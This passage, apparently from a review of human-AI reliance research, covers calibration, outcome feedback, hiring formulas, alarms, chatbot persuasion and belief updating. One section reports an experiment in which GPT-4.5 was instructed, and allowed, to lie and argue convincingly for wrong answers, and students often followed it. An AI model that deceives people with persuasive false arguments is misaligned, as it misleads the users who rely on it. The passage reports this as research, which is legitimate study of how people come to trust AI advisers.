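Late verdicts are hard to learn from because, under Li and Steyvers's update rule, learning requires the outcome of each piece of advice and the confidence that came with it. A full game contained 14 recommendations but only one final score. A player who cannot tell which recommendation caused a loss cannot know whether the aid was confident in it.

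The experiment does not show whether confidence scores help with this problem, because the researchers analysed the two groups together. With groups of 13, it could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation. The confidence scores also measured how strongly an aid favoured an action, not the chance that the action would succeed. The effect of delaying the verdicts is unknown, because nobody played with immediate verdicts and a running score was visible during the game.

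### Whether better calibration changes what people do

If people can learn to correct for a badly calibrated aid, designers have less reason to fix its calibration. Nizri and colleagues tested the effect of calibrating an aid in the rain experiment described earlier and in a second experiment, where 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Each participant saw 20 cases and learned the true outcome after each. Calibration reduced the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. It did not change people's trust or how closely their decisions followed the probabilities.

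The measure of how closely people followed the probabilities was a correlation, which can miss an important effect of poor calibration. If an aid added ten percentage points to every chance of rain and people cancelled more outings as a result, the correlation could stay the same.

The correlation was highest for the version described earlier that exaggerated the calibrated probabilities, turning 80% into about 94% and 20% into about 13%. Part of the improvement may have come from giving people larger differences to respond to. But another group, which saw similarly exaggerated probabilities paired with random outcomes, followed the probabilities less closely and had the lowest trust of any group. Twenty outcomes were apparently enough for people to notice that the forecasts were worthless, even if they were too few to reveal a gap of several points.

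The calibration of an aid's confidence did affect people's accuracy in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, 126 people identified which of three American cities a photograph showed, with advice from an aid that was right 70% of the time. The advice raised their accuracy by 11.9 points when the aid's average confidence was also 70%, but by only 6.5 points when it was 60% and 7.2 points when it was 80%. Fewer than 30% of the people with a miscalibrated aid noticed the mismatch.

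In a second experiment, another 126 people read whether the aid was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, then did ten practice cases with verdicts. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated aid now recognised the problem, but their accuracy gains were barely different, at 7.0 points for the underconfident aid and 8.0 for the overconfident one. People warned about an overconfident aid followed less of its wrong advice but also less of its correct advice. They trusted its answers less as well as its confidence, although it was still right more often than they were.

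This result looks less encouraging than the one from the dot task, where people corrected for both kinds of miscalibration. But the dot-task participants had 50 verdicts to learn from, and the confidence they saw separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Li and Yang's participants had only ten verdicts, and the aid's confidence stayed within 15 points of its average. They also got the verdicts and the warning together, so the experiment cannot show which of the two lowered their trust.

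The display that best helps people make decisions may also differ from the one that best teaches them to decide alone. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They first saw the correct answer after each of 100 cases, then practised with an aid that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked without the answers or the aid. During practice, one group saw well-calibrated probabilities, another saw more cautious ones that understated the aid's accuracy, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

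Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. According to a log-odds model like Li and Steyvers's, when people in this group gave a 90% chance of cancer, the true frequency was about 68% before practice and about 77% afterwards. They had mostly learned to give less extreme estimates, and were not clearly better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. A well-calibrated aid that is nearly always right must show probabilities close to 0% or 100% in most cases, so it gives learners few examples of doubtful cases.

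## The person's accuracy combined with the machine's accuracy

An aid that is right 80% of the time can help someone who is right 70% of the time alone, but someone who is right 90% of the time would usually do better to ignore it. To choose between the aid's answer and their own, people need to know both the aid's accuracy and their own. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) predicts that people's use of an aid depends on the difference between its reliability and the reliability of doing the task by hand.

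The comparison matters most when the person and the aid disagree. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability p, the aid is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the aid is right is

q × (1 − p) / [q × (1 − p) + p × (1 − q)]

| | Aid right 70% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person right 60% of the time | 61% | 86% |
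| Person right 80% of the time | 37% | 69% |

People who know only that they are right 80% of the time cannot tell whether to give way when they disagree with the aid, because its chance of being right in a disagreement could be 37% or 69%, depending on the aid's overall accuracy. Knowing only the aid's accuracy is not enough either, because an aid that is right 70% of the time is the better bet only for people who are right less often than that.

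Giving people both figures seems an obvious remedy, but the largest experiment to try it found no effect.

### Hiring with a formula

In *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020) recruited 900 people with at least two years of hiring experience. Participants judged 20 pairs of job candidates using each candidate's scores for cognitive ability, conscientiousness and an unstructured interview. For each pair, they predicted how well both candidates would perform, from 0% (worse than all other employees) to 100% (better than all others), and chose one to hire.

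The aid was a formula that gave cognitive ability a weight of 0.5, conscientiousness 0.4 and the interview 0.1. The screen displayed each candidate's weighted scores, so participants could get the formula's prediction by adding three numbers. After each decision, participants learned how far off their own prediction was, how far off the formula's was, both, or neither.

The paper's sample feedback screen shows why one error alone can be ambiguous. A participant had predicted 50% for a candidate, the formula had predicted 25.1%, and the candidate's actual performance was 3%. Someone who learned only that the formula was off by 22.1 points would know that the true figure was either 3% or 47.2%. Their own prediction would then be off by either 47 points or 2.8, so they would also need to know their own error to tell whether the formula had done much better or much worse than they had.

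Thiele and colleagues predicted that each kind of feedback would increase reliance on the formula and that people who got both would rely on it most. They measured reliance by how often people hired the candidate the formula favoured and by how close people's predictions were to the formula's.

Neither kind of feedback had a significant main effect on either measure, and the two did not interact. Judging by the reported correlations, each kind of feedback changed agreement with the formula's hiring choices by about half a percentage point or less. The significance tests make an increase of more than about three points unlikely. This null result is fairly informative about the main effects, unlike many of those described earlier, which came from samples too small to rule out a useful effect. It is less informative about the interaction, whose size the paper does not report.

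The only effect of feedback appeared over time. Over the 20 decisions, the predictions of people who were not told their own errors drifted slightly away from the formula's, while those of people who were told stayed about as close. The drift was tiny, with progress through the task accounting for about 0.02% of the variation in how closely people's predictions matched the formula's. The researchers had not predicted this effect, and they tested 14 effects across the two measures, so it could well be due to chance.

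### Why the feedback may have failed

The groups may have differed less than they seem to. The sample screen, which comes from the condition with both kinds of feedback, also shows the candidates' actual performance. Thiele and colleagues do not say whether people who got only one kind of feedback saw this too. If they did, they could have worked out the error they weren't shown by subtraction, so all three feedback groups would have had access to the same information. That would explain why there was no interaction, but not why these groups relied on the formula no more than people who got no feedback.

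The outcomes were also very noisy. The researchers generated each candidate's performance by adding a random error to the formula's prediction, so the formula was the best possible predictor. Even so, when it predicted 50%, the candidate's actual performance fell outside the range from 27% to 73% about a third of the time, and the formula missed by about 17.5 points on average. Someone who predicted 60% for the same candidates would have missed by about 19 points on average and would have been closer than the formula 42% of the time. The screen never gave a running total, so a participant with both kinds of feedback would have had to average 80 separate errors to see that the formula was more accurate.

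Seeing the formula miss so often may even have discouraged people from relying on it. Thiele and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people relied less on an aid after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes were larger. This effect could have counteracted any increase in reliance from learning that the formula was better.

Alternatively, the instructions may have left people little to learn from feedback. Everyone read beforehand that cognitive ability was a good predictor, conscientiousness a moderate one and the interview a weak one, so people may already have been weighing the scores much as the formula did. Thiele and colleagues doubt this. People whose predictions were close to the formula's were only slightly more likely to agree with its hiring choices (a correlation of 0.138), which suggests that they were not following it closely. But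 the paper gives no average agreement rate, so it is hard to tell how much reliance could have increased.

The researchers also suggest that hiring managers are used to trusting their intuition, whereas earlier studies mostly tested students or general online samples. Their own data offer little support for this, since years of hiring experience had almost no correlation with trust in the formula (−0.005) or with agreement on whom to hire (−0.004). But everyone in the sample had at least two years' experience, so the study cannot show how novices would have responded.

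The noise seems the most convincing of these explanations because it follows from how the researchers built the task. If it is correct, feedback should work better when the aid is clearly superior and the verdicts are easy to read.

### An alarm better or worse than its user

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested feedback under such conditions. They asked 80 students to act as quality inspectors and decide from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. An alarm system gave a red cue ("Sort out") or a green one ("Pass"). The alarm was better at the task than the student for half of them, and worse for the other half. In each half, 20 students read "you were right" or "you were wrong" after every decision, and the other 20 did not.

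This feedback was nominally about the person only, but because there were only two options, it also revealed whether the alarm had been right. The students had first done the task without the alarm, which gave them some idea of their own ability.

The table gives sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well people told faulty products from intact ones. The students averaged 1.79 unaided, or about 81% correct. The conversion to percentages assumes no bias towards either answer.

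| Alarm | Alarm alone | Person with alarm, no verdicts | Person with alarm, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the person | 2.60 (90%) | 2.00 (84%) | 2.48 (89%) |
| Worse than the person | 1.05 (70%) | 1.60 (79%) | 1.61 (79%) |

With the better alarm, students who got verdicts did almost as well as the alarm alone, while those without verdicts did not do significantly better than they had unaided. With the worse alarm, students did worse than they had unaided, whether or not they got verdicts. The interaction between verdicts and the quality of the alarm was significant (p = 0.02).

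The figures for reliance suggest that verdicts may have made people follow alarms more in general, rather than teaching them when an alarm deserved to be followed. Following alarms more helped only when the alarm was good. Wiczorek and Meyer measured how far each cue shifted people's threshold for calling a product faulty, in standard deviations. Verdicts increased the shift after a green cue from 0.6 to 1.2 with the better alarm and from 0.2 to 0.5 with the worse one. They increased the shift after a red cue from 0.8 to 1.1 and from 0.5 to 0.6, respectively. The increases were larger with the better alarm, but not significantly so.

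According to the paper's abstract, feedback increased trust, but its results show no detectable effect. Trust in the better alarm averaged 3.4 out of 5 with verdicts and 3.3 without. Reliance did change, and people's confidence in their decisions rose, from 3.2 to 4.0 with the better alarm.

All 80 students had also received verdicts during training, on 60 products without the alarm and 80 with it. The experiment therefore compares students who kept getting verdicts with students who stopped getting them. Even after 80 verdicts with the better alarm, students used it too little once the verdicts stopped.

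### Making people take in their own accuracy

People may ignore an aid because they overestimate themselves. Sieck and Arkes (2005) tried several ways to correct this overconfidence in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. Their participants predicted whether people in a real survey thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. For each respondent, participants saw facts such as age, political party and attendance at religious services. They could also click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which they knew had been right 77% of the time on the data used to build it. It was right about 74% of the time on the new cases.

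Participants knew the equation's accuracy but lacked an accurate view of their own. The researchers tried to give them one in a first block of cases, then tested them in a second block without feedback.

| Feedback in the first block | Viewed the equation | Agreed with it | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1:* none | 43% | about 80% | 65% |
| *Experiment 1:* correct answers | 30% | about 80% | 65% |
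| *Experiment 2:* correct answers | 29% | 81% | 67% |
| *Experiment 2:* correct answers and a graph | 26% | 81% | 67% |
| *Experiment 3:* none | 48% | 78% | 64% |
| *Experiment 3:* a graph and questions about it | 68% | 87% | 68% |

In the first experiment, seeing the correct answers to 120 cases did not make people less overconfident or more willing to consult the equation. The drop from 43% to 30% could be due to chance.

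The graph in the second experiment compared each person's accuracy with their average confidence and broke the results down by whether the person had agreed with the equation. It had no detectable effect, even though it gave people the information they needed.

Some participants in that experiment also paused every 40 cases to consider whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. In the second block, these people viewed the equation more often, 39% of the time without the graph and 48% with it. The pauses may have worked by making people look at the equation more during the first block, so that they got used to it. Their overconfidence did not fall. Pauses and the graph together did best numerically, but their interaction was not significant.

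In the third experiment, people had to recall from their graph their accuracy, their average confidence and how much they should adjust their confidence. They consulted the equation more, agreed with it more and made more correct predictions than a group without feedback. Both groups' confidence was 74% in the second block, but the feedback group's overconfidence fell from 10 points to 6 because they were right more often.

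Sieck and Arkes attribute the result to the deeper processing that the questions required. That is plausible, but the second and third experiments also differed in when people received the equation. In the second, people had it from the start and had 120 cases in which to get used to ignoring it. In the third, they received it only after they had seen their own results. A poor score may be more persuasive just before someone decides how to use a new aid than after they have formed a habit.

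Even after the successful feedback, people greatly overestimated how often they were right when they disagreed with the equation. At the end of the third experiment, those who had answered the questions believed they had been right in 54% of their disagreements, but the actual figure was about 20%. For the other group, the figures were 61% and about 25%. Overall accuracy doesn't show how badly people do when they overrule a better aid, because most of their correct answers are ones on which they and the aid agree.

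Even when people know both totals, they may not rely on a more accurate aid. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second. The students saw an aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end, some learned how many errors they and the aid had made. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen photographs. Among those who knew that the aid had done far better, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar study, 67% of students did so after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

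These choices left the students worse off, but they do not show that the totals had no effect, because the report does not give the corresponding figures for students who never saw the totals. The students also had to let the aid make all ten decisions or none, and someone who would take its advice on a doubtful photograph might still refuse to let it answer for them.

### What the successful feedback had in common

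Having the right information does not explain why feedback worked in some experiments and failed in others. The graph in Sieck and Arkes's second experiment showed people how accurate they were when they disagreed with the equation, and the soldier task gave people both their own total and the machine's. People in both experiments still relied on their own judgment.

A better candidate explanation is whether people saw the aid's answer when they got the verdict. In Wiczorek and Meyer's task, the cue appeared automatically, so every verdict was evidence about both the person and the alarm. In Sieck and Arkes's first experiment, participants looked at the equation in fewer than half the cases. When they did not look, they could learn from the correct answer whether they had been right, but not whether the equation had been. The people who most needed to discover that the equation was better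 were therefore the least likely to get the evidence. In the hiring task, people who learned only their own errors could compare themselves with the formula only if they had worked out its prediction.

The quality of the evidence also differed. The better alarm was right 90% of the time, and its users got 200 simple verdicts while they were being tested, whereas the hiring managers got 20 rounds of noisy errors. A summary can average noisy outcomes for people, but the two experiments by Sieck and Arkes suggest that people may have to work through the summary before it affects them. No experiment has varied these features separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

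Asking people to reflect on their own confidence is not a substitute for telling them their accuracy. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying an aid's likelihood of being correct significantly improved how appropriately people relied on it, but prompting them to reflect on their confidence did not. The overconfidence that Sieck and Arkes found may be the reason, since people who misjudge their own accuracy will carry that error into comparing it with the aid's.

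Knowing the overall accuracy of the person and the aid is not enough to decide whose answer to choose in a particular case. A doctor may be less accurate than an aid overall but more accurate with rare diseases. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated how likely the person and the aid each were to be right on each case. In an experiment with 293 people, they tested three ways of using these estimates to guide people towards whichever was more likely to be correct. These led to more appropriate trust than displaying the aid's confidence alone. This is some of the best evidence that information about the person can add to information about the aid, provided the information about the person varies from case to case.

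### Blaming the aid for the result

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found that an aid's error reduced trust more if the person's final answer was also wrong. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures and later chose, 40 times, which of two pictures they had seen. Each time, they answered alone, saw an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

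| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |

In the first two rows, the person started with the right answer and the aid was wrong. Trust fell by 3.7 points if the person kept their answer and by 5.0 if they switched to the aid's, although the two errors are equal evidence of the aid's accuracy. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

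The difference may not be entirely a bias, though. People chose whether to switch, and those who did may have trusted the aid more at that moment, so they had more trust to lose. The aid had also led them to give up a correct answer, and people might reasonably mind that more than bad advice they had ignored. Ahn's participants reacted similarly when predicting second dates, relying less on the aid after it had misled them.

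Correct advice also raised trust more when it led people to correct a wrong answer (1.9 points) than when they had already been right (1.2 points). This makes sense if trust is partly a judgement of whether the aid is better than oneself. But when people had started with a wrong answer, trust rose by about as much whether or not they took the correct advice, so a good result added no significant trust.

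An error changed trust about three times as much as a success did, so an aid needs several correct answers to make up for one mistake. Based on the averages in the table, an aid that is right 80% of the time gains roughly 5 to 8 points of trust from four successes and loses 4 to 5 from one error. At 70% accuracy, the gains no longer reliably offset the losses. Consistent with this, trust after the last case averaged 57 for the aid with 70% accuracy, 74 for the one with 80% and 82 for the one with 90%.

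Yang and colleagues measured trust but did not analyse whether people followed the next piece of advice. Their results imply that verdicts can damage trust most among people who follow the aid, because they repeat its errors.

### When the aid gets better or worse

If an aid's accuracy changes, its past accuracy is a poor guide, so people need to notice when it has become more or less accurate relative to them. Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, tested whether feedback on the aid's performance or on the person's own helps more with this. Two groups of ten people, each given one kind of feedback, identified targets with an automated aid whose reliability changed by different amounts and for different lengths of time.

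People who got feedback on the aid adjusted their estimates of its reliability sooner when it changed, especially when the changes were large and long-lasting. Their trust ratings and performance were no different. With ten people per group, however, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. No group got both kinds of feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether combining them would have helped.

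*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) reports a larger experiment that gave people evidence about both their own accuracy and the machine's. Eighty people judged whether images contained more orange or blue pixels, when the split was 51 to 49. An aid recommended an answer, and after each of 300 trials participants learned the true answer and whether they had been right. For half of them, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points, with 50 trials at each level. For the rest, it fell from 100% to 50%.

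Trust did not follow the aid's accuracy in either group. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even though it ended up no better than chance. Their confidence in their own ability did not change detectably.

Each step was hard to notice. When accuracy changes from 70% to 80%, the standard error of the difference between two blocks of 50 trials is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 50)

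or about 9 points, nearly as large as the change itself. But this cannot explain why trust failed to respond to the whole change. An aid that is always right and one that is right half the time are easy to tell apart after 50 verdicts.

Yang's participants adjusted their trust from one verdict to the next, so the stability here is surprising. They rated the aid immediately after each verdict, while Holland and Neyedli asked for ratings only every ten trials. Frequent ratings may encourage people to react to the latest result. The two experiments also used different tasks, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

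People's accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, but this does not show that they adapted to it, because someone who accepted every recommendation would be right exactly as often as the aid. Accuracy tracked the aid's more closely in the group that began with the perfect aid, which suggests that these people were more inclined to keep following the aid as it got worse. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as complacency.

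Holland and Neyedli propose that feedback stabilised trust, citing earlier experiments without feedback in which trust fell over time. But all their own participants got feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the stable trust.

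## Chatbot arguments with and without the correct answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues compared people who saw the correct answers with people who did not, a comparison that Holland and Neyedli's experiment lacked. Both groups used a chatbot that argued for its answers. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed a chatbot with a good record far more often than one with a bad record, while people who never saw the correct answers followed both about equally.

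### Five conversations

Students first answered 30 two-option questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and students had to choose whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. The researchers had picked questions that people often get wrong, and students averaged 49% correct, about the same as guessing.

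Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, GPT-4.5, and answered them again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it defended the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. These conversations covered two questions that the student had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong.

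The fifth conversation measured reliance by how often students switched answers, since the chatbot always argued against the student's original answer. In the first two experiments, this last question was one the student had been unsure about, and the chatbot was right about half the time regardless of its record. A difference between the groups should therefore reflect the chatbot's record.

Some unsure students would have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's original confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence in the last answer averaged about 21%, which gives a chance rate of roughly 40%.

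The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in Experiment 2 did not.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Switched, correct answers shown | Switched, correct answers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

The gap between the best and worst records was 34 points with the correct answers and 1 point without them, and the two gaps differed significantly (p = 0.03). But the two experiments ran at different times, so the students may have differed in other ways.

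Even after seeing the chatbot make four mistakes in a row, students followed it at well above the chance rate. With two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite answer. Few students seem to have done this. Similarly, many people in the dot task never learned to use reversed confidence.

Students' opinions of the chatbot did not match what they did. In Experiment 1, students rated their likelihood of following the never-right chatbot in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% switched to its answer. In Experiment 2, students thought the never-right chatbot had made more mistakes than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a 7-point scale), but followed both equally. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) also reports that people rated chatbots as more trustworthy than human advisers,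 but donated similar amounts whichever had advised them. The chatbots and the humans had recommended almost the same amounts, so the higher trust had little chance to affect the donations.

### Why the record went unnoticed

Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people who aren't told whether answers are correct judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Students in these experiments couldn't judge the chatbot this way, because they had been right on exactly two of the first four questions, and the chatbot agreed with them on two whether it was always right or always wrong.

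In ordinary use, someone who is right 70% of the time would agree with an always-right chatbot in 70% of cases and with an always-wrong one in 30%. The finding that people cannot judge a chatbot without the correct answers therefore applies best to subjects they know little about.

Students did resist some of the false arguments. When the chatbot disagreed with them in the first four conversations of Experiment 2, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was never right. But this resistance did not carry over to the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

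### Argument, record and correct answers together

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to eight groups of 39 to 61. They either talked with the chatbot or saw only a one-line hint stating its answer. The chatbot's first four answers were all right or all wrong, and students either saw the correct answers or did not. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The chatbot always defended a wrong answer to it, so any student who changed their answer made a mistake.

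| Form of advice | Correct answers | Switched, always-right record | Switched, never-right record | Effect of a good record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Shown | 67% | 21% | +46 points |
| Conversation | Hidden | 38% | 48% | −10 points |
| Hint | Shown | 25% | 6% | +19 points |
| Hint | Hidden | 19% | 16% | +3 points |

Conversation had a large main effect, with 42% of students switching after a conversation and 17% after a hint. Averaged over the four groups in each case, about 30% of students switched whether or not they were shown the correct answers. Showing the answers had almost no main effect because it increased reliance on the chatbot with a good record and reduced reliance on the one with a bad record.

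In conversations, the effect of the chatbot's record clearly depended on whether the correct answers were shown (p < 0.001). When the answers were hidden, the never-right chatbot had a 10-point advantage, but this could easily be chance, since the rough 95% interval runs from a 10-point disadvantage to a 30-point advantage.

The results show no sign that argument and correct answers strengthened or weakened each other's average effect. The share of students persuaded was 28.5 points higher with conversations than with hints when students saw the correct answers, and 25.5 points higher when they did not. The difference between these two effects (the interaction) is 3 points, with a rough interval of −13 to 19.

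It is less clear whether students learned more from seeing the correct answers when the chatbot argued than when it only gave hints. Seeing the answers increased the effect of a good record by 56 points when the chatbot argued and by 16 points when it gave hints. A rough interval for this 40-point difference is 8 to 72, calculated from the group sizes. But the researchers' planned test compared odds instead, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.31).

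The results differ because so few students followed the hints. Among those who saw the correct answers, a good record multiplied the odds of switching by about 7.6 in conversations and 5.2 with hints. These effects are similar in relative terms. Percentage points are more useful for counting mistakes, while odds account for the fact that a hint followed by 6% of people cannot become much less persuasive. Jones and colleagues conclude that the results fit a simple explanation, in which students learned how often the chatbot's answers were right and conversation made any answer more persuasive.

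They also conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits the first two experiments, where the switch rate was already near 90%, so a good record could raise it only a little. It fits the third less well, since showing the correct answers raised the rate of switching to the always-right chatbot's answer from 38% to 67%. Trust may therefore grow when people start out sure of their own answer.

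The correct answers also showed students how accurate they themselves had been. They had been confident about all four earlier questions but wrong on two. They were wrong whenever they disagreed with the always-right chatbot and right whenever they disagreed with the never-right one. Reliance may therefore have changed partly because students' trust in their own confident answers changed.

### Whether argument exposed mistakes

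On the last question of Experiment 3, argument did harm because it led more students to abandon correct answers than a hint did. The results from the earlier conversations are more favourable to argument. The table includes only questions on which the chatbot disagreed with students who never saw the correct answers. The last two columns show sensitivity and bias, calculated with the formulas given earlier.

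| Form of advice | Switched when the chatbot was right | Switched when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.93 | −0.41 |
| Hint | 25% | 32% | −0.21 | +0.57 |

Arguments made students more willing to accept advice in general, but also better at telling good advice from bad. The comparison was exploratory, and the advantage of true arguments was too small to detect in students' first conversations (65% versus 59%).

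Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements from all four experiments and found that the advantage of true arguments over false ones grew with people's confidence in their original answers. True arguments were about 1 point more persuasive when people had been 50% confident and about 17 points more persuasive when they had been 90% confident. Most of the difference came from people who were already right, who were harder to mislead the more confident they were. Argument therefore helped people catch mistakes mainly on questions they already understood, and those who most needed advice were about as likely to accept a false argument as a true one.

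Part of the advantage of true arguments came from the chatbot abandoning its position. It did this in 8% of conversations where it had to defend a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 where it defended a true one. On the sourdough question, it did this in 54% of conversations where it had to argue for day 5. After excluding all conversations in which it did this, the overall advantage was no longer quite significant (p = 0.053), although the link with confidence remained.

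Written reasoning helped people catch errors more in Cohen's law-test experiment than in Jones's experiment, perhaps because Cohen's students could check the reasoning against the question. Many of Jones's questions required outside knowledge, and GPT-4.5 was instructed to make false answers convincing.

### Other advisers and better motivation

Experiment 4 replaced the students with 386 adults recruited online, and everyone who received advice saw the correct answers. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and had been right in all or half of the first four conversations. On the last question, people switched to GPT-5's answer 90% of the time if it had been right all four times and 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may have given human advisers less credit for being right because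 those advisers explained their answers badly. Even when defending a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

In all four experiments, each person had only five conversations, all in a single session. In Experiment 1, the conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The chatbots had to argue for an assigned answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may correct itself when someone questions it. People earned nothing extra for being right, so they may have taken less care than they would with a decision that mattered to them.

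Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether better motivation would help. All participants solved reasoning puzzles, most of them with a chatbot they could choose to consult, which was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right.

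| Type of puzzle | Correct, no pay or verdicts | Correct, pay and verdicts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% | 12.5 points |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% | 14.8 points |
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% | 21.8 points |

Combining pay and verdicts helped people resist wrong answers, but the gain was largest on puzzles without a chatbot. People may have thought harder about every puzzle without becoming better at judging the chatbot. Even with pay and verdicts, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer followed it 58% of the time. Shaw and Nave always gave pay and verdicts together, so the effect of each on its own is unknown.

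### When a reported belief does not change

Jones and colleagues asked for opinions of the chatbot only at the end, but Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked after every case. Each of their 240 participants used a simulated AI for ten cases each of grammar checking (where the AI was right 30% of the time), travel planning (60%) and answering questions about pictures (90%). In each case, people chose between answering themselves and letting the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

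The researchers compared these estimates with a Bayesian benchmark, which shows how far a belief should move given its starting point and strength. If someone starts with belief p, held as firmly as if it rested on S earlier cases, then after c correct answers and f wrong ones the belief should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Under the benchmark, someone who starts at 70% with a strength of 10 should fall to 7/11, or about 64%, after one wrong answer. On average, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this example would leave them at about 67%. Their estimates also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy was different.

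The estimates moved unevenly, which the average does not show. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of estimates did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved by about 95% of the benchmark, compared with 49% for all estimates.

People's beliefs can change even when their reported estimates don't. Suppose someone's belief that the AI will be right falls from 70% to 67%, 64% and then 61% after three mistakes, but they round their answers to the nearest 10. They will report 70%, 60% and 60%. Two of these reports show no change, and the other shows a fall of 10 points when the belief fell by only 3. Rounding can make people look unresponsive in most cases and too responsive in the rest. For the same reason, the 95% figure does not show that people were nearly ideal learners whenever they paid attention.

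Sometimes there is also little change to report. If the person in the earlier example first sees the AI answer correctly, their belief should rise only from 70% to about 73%. The odds that an estimate would change were about 3.8 times as high after a completely unexpected result as after a fully expected one.

Rounding and expected results probably cannot explain every flat report. Someone who starts at 70% with a strength of 10 and then sees the AI get only three of ten grammar cases right should end at 50%, and rounding to the nearest 10 would not hide a fall that large. Some participants never changed their estimate during any of the three tasks. At the end of a task, their estimates were about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else, although both groups had received equally surprising feedback. They may not have learned from the feedback, or may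 have stopped bothering to update their answers.

Counting unchanged estimates would understate how often feedback works. The average change can be the same whether feedback has a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few. For example, the average falls by 2 points if feedback lowers every estimate by 2 points or lowers one estimate in ten by 20 points. It is also impossible to tell from the data how much the correct answers contributed, because everyone saw them.

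Reported beliefs are still useful, since people in the original experiment were more likely to let the AI answer when their last estimate of its accuracy was higher. But Jones's students noticed some of the chatbot's mistakes without following it any less, so a change in reported beliefs is not enough to show that feedback has improved reliance.

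## An experiment that would compare all the combinations

The four kinds of feedback, which are confidence, process information, outcome feedback and ground truth, make six pairs. To measure how the two kinds in a pair interact, an experiment must test each kind both present and absent. The table shows how close researchers have come to doing this.

| Pair | Closest experiments | Was each kind both present and absent? |
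|---|---|---|
| Process information and ground truth | Ahn and colleagues; Jones and colleagues | Yes, but each case had only two possible answers, so a verdict would have revealed the truth |
| Process information and confidence | Tatasciore and colleagues | Partly: everyone saw some of the aid's reasoning |
| Process information and outcome feedback | None that separates the verdict from the correct answer | No |
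| Confidence and outcome feedback | Pescetelli and Yeung; *As Confidence Aligns* | No: everyone learned how confident the adviser was |
| Confidence and ground truth | *As Confidence Aligns* | No: everyone saw the aid's confidence, and there were only two answers |
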